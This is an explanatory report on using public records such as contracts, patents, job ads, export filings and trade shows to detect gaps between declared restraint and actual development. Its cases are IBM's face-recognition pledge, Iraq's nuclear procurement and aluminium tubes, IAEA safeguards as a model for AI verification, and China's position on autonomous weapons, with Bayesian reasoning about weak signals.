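# Detecting gaps between declared AI restraint and actual industrial development

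## What counts as a gap, and how public records can show one

Companies and governments sometimes publicly promise not to build, sell or use a particular kind of artificial intelligence. Robot makers have promised not to arm their machines, technology firms have promised not to sell face recognition to the police, and developers of the most capable AI models have promised not to go past certain limits without further safeguards. No inspectorate checks most of these promises, so outsiders have to rely on public evidence such as contract notices, patents, job advertisements, customs data and displays at arms fairs. This evidence sometimes shows that a company or government is building what it promised not to build, but it can also miss such work or suggest work that nobody is doing.

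On 8 June 2020 IBM (2020) told members of the US Congress, in a letter about police reform, that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Three years later Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office (2023), published a notice that it had awarded IBM's British subsidiary a contract for a system to match fingerprints and faces. The Home Office described the last of the contract's five stages as "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding quotes an IBM spokesman who denied that the contract conflicts with the letter.

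A declared restraint, such as IBM's letter, is a public statement by a firm or state that it will not develop, sell or use a given capability, or will do so only within stated limits. A gap is a difference between that declared restraint and what the same actor develops, sells or enables. The exact words matter on both sides of the comparison. A promise not to sell a capability is not a promise to stop developing it, and a promise about police in one country does not cover police elsewhere. Press reports tend to omit such limits. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, kept the words "general purpose" in the body of the story but not in the headline, so anyone who remembered only the headline would take the later contract for a plain breach.

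### Five findings that look alike from outside

Identifying a gap is not in itself an accusation, because an outsider who sees a firm or state working on something it seemed to have renounced may be looking at a broken pledge, a loophole, a diversion, an openly withdrawn pledge, or a conditional pledge whose condition was never met.

A pledge is broken only if it is in force, its wording covers the activity, and the actor that made it is the one doing the activity. A fairly clear example from arms control is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the American account, in which the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty about five years after Russia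 began developing the missile in question. Russia denied the charge, took about two more years to finish testing, and by the American count had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Even with spy satellites and a treaty to enforce, the United States took years to make its accusation, though it probably caught the violation before it mattered much militarily.

The United States openly withdrew from the same treaty on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. A photograph of the launch would have looked like evidence of a violation, but the test was not a violation because it took place after the withdrawal.

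A loophole is wording in a pledge that formally permits the observed activity. The phrase "general purpose" in IBM's pledge may be one, since a matching system built to order for one ministry is arguably not a general-purpose product. A firm may create a loophole deliberately or through careless drafting, and public records rarely show which.

Diversion means that a product reaches a disavowed use through a buyer or intermediary, with or without the maker's knowledge. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement contracts to identify buyers of these chips. Between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. They used their academic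 status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. These contracts are good evidence about the buyer, but they don't show whether the manufacturer sold to a distributor in good faith or ignored signs of diversion.

Whether a company has broken a conditional pledge depends on what the pledge requires while its condition is unmet. In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology, so a sale before such a law would break the pledge. But a company that promises to stop if its rivals do can carry on without breaking its promise if they never stop, even if many people remember the promise as unconditional.

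### The five public signals

A public signal is a trace of industrial activity that an outsider can lawfully find. The five most useful kinds reveal a capability at different stages between idea and sale.

Patent applications record ideas at the earliest stage of development, but patent offices usually publish them 18 months after the first filing, so the public sees them late. They are also weak evidence that a company intends to build the invention. Companies file on inventions they never mean to make, to block competitors or to have something to trade in licensing talks, and their lawyers list as many possible uses as they can because a broad list may help the claim.

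Job advertisements show what staff a company is seeking for a project. The employer publishes them on its own site or through recruitment platforms such as Greenhouse and Lever, and usually takes them down once it has filled the post, so an outsider has to save them while they are online. A vacancy for someone who knows weapons systems may mean that the firm has a weapons project, or that it wants someone to screen its customers or defend its products against attack.

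Procurement records come from the buyer. Public bodies in many countries have to advertise larger contracts and announce who won them, on portals such as Find a Tender in Britain, TED in the European Union and SAM.gov in the United States. A call for bids shows what a buyer wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation and prototyping. The requests show little about what Chinese units have in the field. An award notice also identifies the supplier, but it does not show delivery. The Wire China traced a 2022 award, worth about $117,000, under which the Chinese firm Sitonholy was to supply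 data-processing accelerators to a PLA unit in Guangdong. Records do not show whether the firm fulfilled the contract.

Calls for bids can at least give early notice. The Home Office's 2022 call for bids, *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services*, listed the facial-matching stage before the ministry had chosen a supplier. The innocent explanation for a procurement record is often that the buyer wants the product for a use the supplier never disavowed. The buyer may also have written a later phase into the plan that it will never order.

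Export filings record a sale, or at least a shipment. Exporters and importers file them with customs authorities, some of which release the data, and commercial services such as ImportGenius and Panjiva collect and resell shipment records. Coverage varies a lot by country. Customs categories are also broad, so a server for a hospital and one for a weapons laboratory can have the same code. Goods may also arrive at a port outside the country that will use them.

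Trade shows display products, but an item on a stand may be a mock-up built to test whether anyone would buy the real thing. Exhibitors choose what to show, and organisers publish the list of who came. The Asia Society (2026) counted 204 exhibitors registered in China and 158 in the United States at the World Defense Show in Riyadh in February 2026, but warned that such numbers do not equate to technological capability or market share.

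*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, proposes combining traces like these, much as banks do in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, to find hidden data centres and training runs. The idea is rough, and its author has not tried it. The list of sources came from a GPT model and is offered only as examples. But the underlying intuition, that scattered weak traces can add up to strong evidence, can be worked out with numbers.

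### Why one signal seldom settles a case

A signal is only worth as much as the difference between how often violators produce it and how often everyone else does. The likelihood ratio puts a figure on this: it is how many times more probable a signal is if the actor is violating its pledge than if it is keeping it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

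revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick explains this formula with two boxes of poker chips in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an account of the CIA's 1967 experiments with it. In one box 60% of the chips are red, and in the other 40% are. A gambler who does not know which box is on the table draws a red chip. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 3 to 2, so even odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the box with more red chips.

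As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of actors who make a certain pledge are violating it, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain kind of contract notice turns up for 60% of violators and 15% of compliant actors. The likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, so finding such a notice raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability of a violation from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%. Among 1,000 such actors, the notice would turn up for 60 of the 100 violators and 135 of the 900 compliant actors, so most of the actors it turns up for would be compliant.

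A second signal of the same strength, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 4 again, bringing them to 16 to 9, or a probability of about 64%. A second report from the same source adds nothing, so ten news stories about one contract notice leave the probability at 31%. Zlotnick's team had to make this a rule, because counting each report as separate evidence would have given the most weight to whatever event people talked about most.

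Independent confirmation that the event took place helps, but only to a limited extent. The team gave each doubtful report a reliability rating, the analyst's estimate of the chance that it was true, and raised the likelihood ratio to the power of that rating. With a rating of 0.5, a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2, and the invented starting probability of 10% rises only to 18%. Better sourcing can bring the ratio back up to 4 at most. Official records need a smaller discount than refugees' reports, but they still need one. Four days after the award notice for the IBM contract, the Home Office (2023) corrected the contract's value from £65.7 million, which included tax, to £54.7 million.

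The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 1% of actors were violators, the same first signal would raise the probability to about 4%. Zlotnick found this awkward when the team replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The replay started in January at odds of ten to one against Soviet strategic missiles going to Cuba. The evidence brought the odds to three to one against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. The intelligence was massive but covered few separate subjects, and with so few units of evidence the result depended heavily on the opening guess. Zlotnick thought an analyst could perhaps report only how far the evidence had moved the odds.

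Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that if there is even a small chance of a fault common to all the observations, further agreement can lower confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, there is a 5% chance that the investigator's search has confused the firm with a namesake in the arms trade, so every kind of record comes back positive whatever the firm is doing. The table compares this with a search that cannot make that mistake.

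| Agreeing signals, out of as many looked for | Probability of violation, no shared fault | Probability of violation, 5% chance of shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 26% |
| 2 | 64% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 35% |
| 4 | 97% | 28% |
| 5 | 99% | 22% |

The right-hand column falls after two signals because a real violator produces each signal only 60% of the time and all five only about 8% of the time, whereas a botched search produces all five every time. An investigator with a suspiciously complete file should therefore check the company registration number.

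The strength of a signal also depends on which alternative explanation it is compared with. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a large power massing troops on a small neighbour's border. The troops are strong evidence of invasion if the alternative is peace, but if the alternative is a bluff, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1, because a bluffer would move troops too. "No violation" likewise covers several possibilities. A contract for police face matching is far more probable from a firm that is breaking its pledge than from one that has left the field, but about equally probable from a firm that is using a loophole or has withdrawn its pledge. Further contracts would not separate these last cases from a violation, but the pledge's wording, date and any conditions would.

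### Dual-use, false alarms and silence

Likelihood ratios in AI are low largely because the technology is dual-use, with both permitted and disavowed applications. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a standard example from biological arms control, where one fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Similarly, a computing cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes at once. The more innocent uses a thing has, the more often compliant actors will buy it, and the less its purchase proves. Suppliers add to the ambiguity. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related contracts from the PLA. Close to three-quarters were firms with no declared state ownership, and these often advertise their dual-use products on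 their websites. A robot or camera system from such a firm could be for a military or a civilian customer.

A false alarm is a signal that suggests a violation where there is none. Daley recalls that in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, which is one reason that year's test-ban treaty left out underground tests. The Cuban case also shows how false alarms can lead analysts to discount later reports. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles on the island, and aerial photography confirmed none of them. Analysts had good reason to discount the next such report, but missiles did later arrive. Zlotnick observes that an analyst who doubts refugees because the hypothesis seems far-fetched is using the conclusion to judge the evidence. Discarding all the reports would be no better, since a hundred would then count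 no more than one. The solution was to ask only how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles really were on their way than if they were not.

Finding no record is also evidence, and the same rule gives its weight. With the invented numbers above, 40% of violators and 85% of compliant actors leave no contract notice, a ratio of about 0.47, so a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of violation from 10% to about 5%. This assumes open records. If secrecy means that only 20% of violators leave a notice, against the same 15% of compliant actors, the ratio is 0.94 and the probability falls only to 9.5%.

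Many of the relevant records are closed in this way. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among their 9,000 documents, but the set excluded classified documents, so this is not evidence that the PLA isn't buying any. Others cannot easily repeat the search because the requests are no longer online. McFaul and colleagues, who examined 2,857 award notices, write that their analysis "almost certainly underestimates" what the Chinese defence sector buys. A batch of notices from early 2023 is also missing, apparently for reasons unrelated to secrecy policy, so the first months of the series may show less activity than there was.

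Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects open sources to be effective against rule-breakers who do not hide, such as researchers who go on publishing out of conviction. Covert work is harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Scher still considers weak signals useful for prompting further investigation, at least in the case of lie detectors. Public records are therefore best at finding people who see no need to hide, including firms that believe their contracts fall within the wording of their pledges.

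## Iraq's nuclear purchases, missed before 1991 and misread before 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought equipment abroad for a secret nuclear weapons programme, and foreign governments did not recognise what the purchases, taken together, were for. Ten years later it tried to buy aluminium tubes for artillery rockets, and most American intelligence agencies took them for parts of a nuclear programme that no longer existed. Most of the evidence in both episodes came from spies, licensing offices and inspectors, and little of it was public. But anyone reading contract notices has the same difficulty working out what a purchase is for, and official inquiries have since examined Iraq's purchases in unusual detail.

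### What the inspectors could see

Iraq joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Few declared restraints are as strict, because inspectors checked this one. Under the safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. In Iraq, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, puts these areas at not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but nobody had given the IAEA hard information about it.

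In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, described the country's past nuclear purchases. Between 1979 and 1982 Iraq bought large quantities of uranium from several countries and reported only some of the purchases to the IAEA. After Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share, for example by spinning uranium gas very fast in tubes called centrifuges. In August 1988 German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. Others followed with documents derived from the technology of URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, and Iraq signed contracts with several European firms for critical equipment and the means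 to make key components itself.

Iraq put more of its effort into an older method, electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land in a different place. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and then dropped it. Iraq began building a plant for it at Tarmiya in late 1987 and later told inspectors that the site made transformers. By early 1991 the whole programme employed several thousand people but had only micrograms of enriched uranium from Tarmiya and one working centrifuge on a test stand.

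The IAEA could not have connected these purchases because it did not have the records. Safeguards covered nuclear material at declared sites, while exporters and their governments held the paperwork for items such as machine tools and computers. Between October 1986 and August 1990, the US Commerce Department alone approved some 500 exports of dual-use goods to Iraq, worth about $728 million. Individually, many of these must have looked like ordinary trade with an industrialising country. The IAEA did not establish that Iraq had run what Thorne calls a "highly successful procurement network" for both enrichment and planned weapons work until late 1991, when its teams traced the purchases from inside the country.

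Intelligence agencies had more information, but they were looking for the wrong enrichment equipment. The British assessments are described in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of an inquiry led by Lord Butler. In September 1990 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought Iraq needed at least three years to produce weapons-grade material and another year to have enough for one bomb. It assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. American agencies, which had found no formal, coordinated weapons programme, thought in November 1990 that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. A year later, after inspectors had seized the programme's documents, the Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that Iraq could have had its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted it.

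Electromagnetic separation was thought to be obsolete, but Thorne argues that it was only expensive, and that computers and particle accelerators had made it much more practical since the 1940s. Hardly any analysts were considering the method, so they were unlikely to recognize purchases of magnets or heavy electrical equipment as signs of it.

The British saw the diversion of declared reactor fuel as Iraq's most obvious short cut to a bomb. The danger was real, since in August 1990 Iraq began a crash programme, never completed, to use this fuel. An IAEA inspection that November reassured the British by correctly finding that nobody had touched the fuel. But it gave them almost no information about Tarmiya, which the inspectors had never visited.

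Inspectors got into the other sites only after Iraq lost a war and the Security Council passed a resolution. Iraq's declaration of April 1991 still left out its enrichment plants, according to an IAEA text republished by the Federation of American Scientists. An expert who knew the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge recognised the layout of Tarmiya from photographs, an inspector recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. In June 1991 Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors into two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, and removed material against the inspectors' orders, the IAEA reported that year. During one stand-off, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying enrichment equipment.

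### The aluminium tubes

The surprise of 1991 left analysts afraid of underestimating Iraq again, and they had less information after inspectors left the country in 1998. At the end of 2000 American agencies still saw no major step towards a new nuclear programme. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes 81 millimetres across, made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. That June, part of a Chinese-made shipment was seized in Jordan, giving them samples to measure. By November, according to British intelligence, Iraq wanted 100,000 tubes.

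The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed, as did the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts were the government's specialists in conventional weapons. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA thought so too. Most of the technical dispute concerned five features of the tubes.

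| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Export rules controlled it because of its possible use in centrifuges | Rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Diameter | Close to that of an early centrifuge design | A centrifuge this narrow would do a quarter to a fifth of the work of the prototype Iraq built before 1991 |
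| Wall thickness | Iraq had earlier worked on rotors with thick aluminium walls | Identical to that of Iraq's own rocket, the Nasser-81, whereas a rotor would need metal machined off inside and out |
| Tolerances | Tighter than a rocket seemed to need | Looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which suggested high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 without the tight tolerances |

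The number of tubes also suited rockets better than centrifuges. A programme making one bomb a year would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size. By the Energy Department's count, Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country trying to acquire nuclear weapons had ever run. The order was unremarkable for the rocket factory. In 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of well over 50,000 tubes of the same dimensions and alloy, and the factory's records showed that it had used almost twice as many between 1989 and 1996.

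The tolerances were the most puzzling feature, since rocket experts agreed that they were finer than a rocket needed. One explanation, in Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, is that engineers who lacked confidence in their skill would copy a foreign rocket as exactly as they could. The Nasser-81 was apparently a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa. But the tolerances also made little sense for centrifuges, because the surface would have been machined away, so there was little point in specifying it to a fraction of a millimetre.

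Analysts could have matched the tubes to the Nasser-81 rocket without secret sources. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, and the IAEA had listed the rocket in its earlier catalogues of Iraqi weapons. The army centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

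Both camps agreed that Iraq could, with enough work, turn the tubes into centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers. But the agreement was weak evidence of a secret centrifuge programme, because Iraq would have wanted rockets with or without one. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the order was if Iraq was violating its commitments with how likely it was if Iraq was complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compliant Iraq had a 50% chance of ordering these tubes for its rocket factory, and that a violating Iraq had the same 50% chance plus another 5% for centrifuges. The ratio is 55 to 50, or 1.1, and an initial suspicion of 30% rises to 32%. If the army's analysts had been right that the tubes made poor rockets, and the factory had only a 1% chance of ordering them, the ratio would be 6 to 1 and the same suspicion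 would rise to 72%. The argument therefore depended on how likely the rocket explanation was, which the CIA had chosen not to research.

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA and the army centre called this a cover story, and it could have been one. But Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed analysts' estimate of how likely a nuclear programme was. Some analysts instead counted it as further evidence of a programme, which meant that no answer from Iraq could have lowered their estimate.

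In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected this reading of the tubes but accepted the conclusion about the programme, because Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines and, reportedly, uranium from Africa. Other purchases might have supported the conclusion without the tubes, but the evidence was thin. The magnets were probably for missiles, and there was no sign that Iraq had obtained the dual-use equipment it was seeking. The American reports of a uranium deal with Niger were based on forged papers, one of which dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that Britain had separate and credible intelligence that Iraqi officials had gone to Niger for uranium, though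 not that they had bought any. An Energy Department analyst later conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, so its agreement with the other agencies was not independent evidence.

The public heard even less of the doubt. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a Washington research group, recalled that senior American officials first presented the tubes in September 2002 as if nobody disagreed. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had written that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminium to a nuclear programme. The government kept that caveat in the dossier it published the same month but omitted that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the tubes substantially. The Committee of Privy Counsellors judged that the omission materially strengthened the impression that the tubes suited centrifuges.

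IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 to examine factories and documents. In March 2003 they reported that Iraq had set the tubes' tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. They considered the tubes unlikely to be related to centrifuges. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group looked for the other parts a centrifuge needs besides a rotor, including bearings, end caps, motor parts and a vacuum casing. It found none of these, nor any drawing of a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre rotor. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the US Senate's intelligence committee found that same year that the information available before the war had already pointed to rockets.

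The rocket explanation still left it unclear why Iraq wanted such precise tubes. In the months before the war, Iraq accepted cruder home-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, which suggests that it did not need the precision. The Iraq Survey Group attributed the continued demand for precision largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to fix the rockets' poor accuracy had tightened the specification without finding the cause, partly to look effective, and nobody wanted to answer for a rejected batch. Outsiders who assume that a buyer's specifications reflect its technical needs will misread such purchases again. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found the evidence for rockets overwhelming, but also thought the British analysts had been right to consider the nuclear explanation carefully.

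### What the IAEA changed

The failure before 1991 led governments to strengthen safeguards, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including certain buildings next to nuclear sites that hold no such material. It must also report its exports of listed nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm that the goods arrived. The IAEA can also visit suspect sites with much less political difficulty. If these rules had applied in the 1980s, Iraq could have been in breach just for not declaring what it was building, and the IAEA would have received some of the records that European governments kept separately.

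Export reports would probably not have settled the question of the tubes. Iraq had not accepted the Protocol at the time, and the list mostly covers equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so a supplier of rocket tubes might have had nothing to report. Iraq's 1996 declaration helped much more to resolve the case, because it gave inspectors a stock of tubes to compare with the new order. It was the best evidence of innocence in this case, although declarations are usually thought of as a way to catch cheats. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the UN's inspectors had been more effective in dismantling Iraq's programmes than people realised at the time.

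*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* contrasts the older safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, with the system under the Additional Protocol, which has no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because there have been only a few known attempts at serious violations and some failures may remain secret.

The IAEA also now routinely uses open sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes its Open Source Information System, which searches the web for nuclear technology keywords and collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. The system updates the collection twice a day, tags each item by country and facility, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, spend between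 five minutes and an hour a day confirming, correcting or discarding entries.

States can also volunteer trade data, such as shipping routes or sales of uranium ore concentrate, which they may report monthly or quarterly. Roughly once a year, the IAEA compares all this with the state's declarations and its inspectors' measurements. Analysts use open-source items mainly to test whether the other information is consistent. For example, when a company announces a new plant, an analyst can check whether the government has declared it.

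### Copying the tools for AI

Krawec assessed how easily each of 24 IAEA verification tools could have a counterpart for AI. The open-source database was rated one of the strongest candidates, because a research organisation could build a public one without permission from any government or company. It could include model releases, research papers, patents, corporate disclosures and shipping records for computing hardware. Voluntary reporting was rated in the middle. AI developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports, detailed safety test results or notice that they were taking part in outside audits. But they can stop whenever they like. A confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA, was rated low because it would need an international body with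 the power to demand it.

Krawec is probably right that an open-source database for AI would be the easiest tool to build, but it would also depend most on the others. Without declarations and inspections, its users would be roughly where the IAEA was in the 1980s, with press speculation about the unseen part of Tuwaitha and nothing to compare it with. The database would still help with companies that publish their commitments and much of their work. Scher thinks the IAEA's practice of reading the scientific literature would transfer cleanly to public AI research.

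The choice of keywords is another weakness. The IAEA's list covers nuclear processes that physicists have known for decades, and Iraq still surprised inspectors by choosing an unfashionable one. AI methods change much faster, so anyone keeping such a list for AI would have to guess which purchases and papers mattered for new techniques.

Nuclear material is a poor comparison for AI hardware because the two differ physically. Obtaining weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. AI chips emit no radiation and have vast civilian uses. Counting them is difficult, and even a perfect count would not show what they were being used for. Scher expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable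 physical footprint.

Investigators in Iraq eventually settled what the tubes were for by measuring them and finding that they matched a rocket. Measuring a chip can't show its purpose, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a hospital's software. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* therefore proposes checking how chips are used, through mechanisms built into the chips, but only for training that uses industrial quantities of specialised hardware. It roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. That estimate assumes that engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software. It also assumes that governments set up at least a partial inspection system early, with powers they can widen quickly, as they did when safeguards grew from research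 reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

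## China's position on autonomous weapons and what its arms industry shows

China has called for a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, while its armed forces and arms makers develop drones and robots that need less and less human help to find and attack targets. Some analysts see a contradiction. Unlike Iraq, which had signed a treaty and admitted inspectors, China has stated its position only in working papers and speeches. These are not binding, and no inspector checks whether China follows them. Outsiders can do little more than compare the wording of these statements with what the Chinese military asks for and what its suppliers patent, advertise and display.

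### What China has declared

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons are roughly those that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. A group of government experts does most of the drafting. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them.

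In December 2016 China backed a "legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of" these weapons, similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The laser protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that China's next paper, of April 2018, no longer supported a protocol and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of groups that want a ban, the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only".

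China repeated its call for a binding instrument at the UN General Assembly in October 2019. In December 2021 its arms control ambassador, Li Song, went further and urged countries, "especially great powers", to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, as the South China Morning Post reported.

The fullest statement is a working paper of July 2022, in which China (2022) proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

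- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control at any point in the task;
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

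China asked for a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", again on the model of the laser protocol. A weapon with only four of them would not be banned. China also wrote that the characteristics should include these five but not be limited to them, which on a literal reading would allow a sixth condition and an even narrower ban. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

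The April 2018 paper used the same five traits to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022 China used them to describe only the weapons it wanted to prohibit, and added that its classification should not hamper further discussion of the definition.

Since then China has attached a condition to its support. In 2024 it said it would back a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and in October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature". The following month China abstained on a UN resolution, supported by 156 states, that urged progress towards such an instrument. In a working paper that month, China (2025) called the CCW the best forum for the subject and hoped for substantive progress soon, but did not mention a ban or the five traits.

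### Weapons that the definition leaves out

China's proposed ban exempts any weapon that its operator can call back, that can tell one kind of target from another, or whose software doesn't evolve during a mission. These exemptions cover nearly everything that armies are known to be developing. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, saw no sign that any military wanted a weapon that its own operators could not stop. An indiscriminate weapon would already break the rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that kept learning in combat would be risky for its owner, because an enemy could try to manipulate what it learned.

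Some existing weapons fit neither category in China's paper, which leaves their treatment open. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source without a person choosing the target. It is not "unacceptable", because it seeks only radars and does not learn, but it does not clearly qualify as "acceptable", because it is not under continuous human control after launch.

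The Chinese military uses a much broader term internally. In 2011, its official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon need not be unstoppable or indiscriminate. As of 2020, Kania had found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met even this definition, though several came close. Kania thought the PLA's abilities very likely went well beyond what open sources could reveal.

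### What the arms industry has shown

On 13 April 2018, the day Chinese diplomats called for the ban, China's air force released details of a forthcoming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for swarm combat. Kania took the timing as a sign that the diplomatic position was unlikely to stop China from building autonomous weapons. But the contest concerned development, and the diplomats had proposed banning only the use of such weapons.

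Exports are harder to reconcile with China's position, because the laser protocol that it held up as a model also covers transfers. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US secretary of defence, warned that Chinese firms were offering Middle Eastern buyers drones that they advertised as fully autonomous, even in carrying out targeted strikes. Esper named no product, but Kania thought he was probably referring to one made by the Chinese company Ziyan. Ziyan claimed in its marketing that its Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone that can carry weapons, could perform complex combat missions autonomously, including precision strikes. The claim about strikes matters most, because a drone that flies itself but waits for an order to fire is still an ordinary armed drone. But it is unclear from the claim whether the drone also chooses its own targets or attacks only those that a person has assigned.

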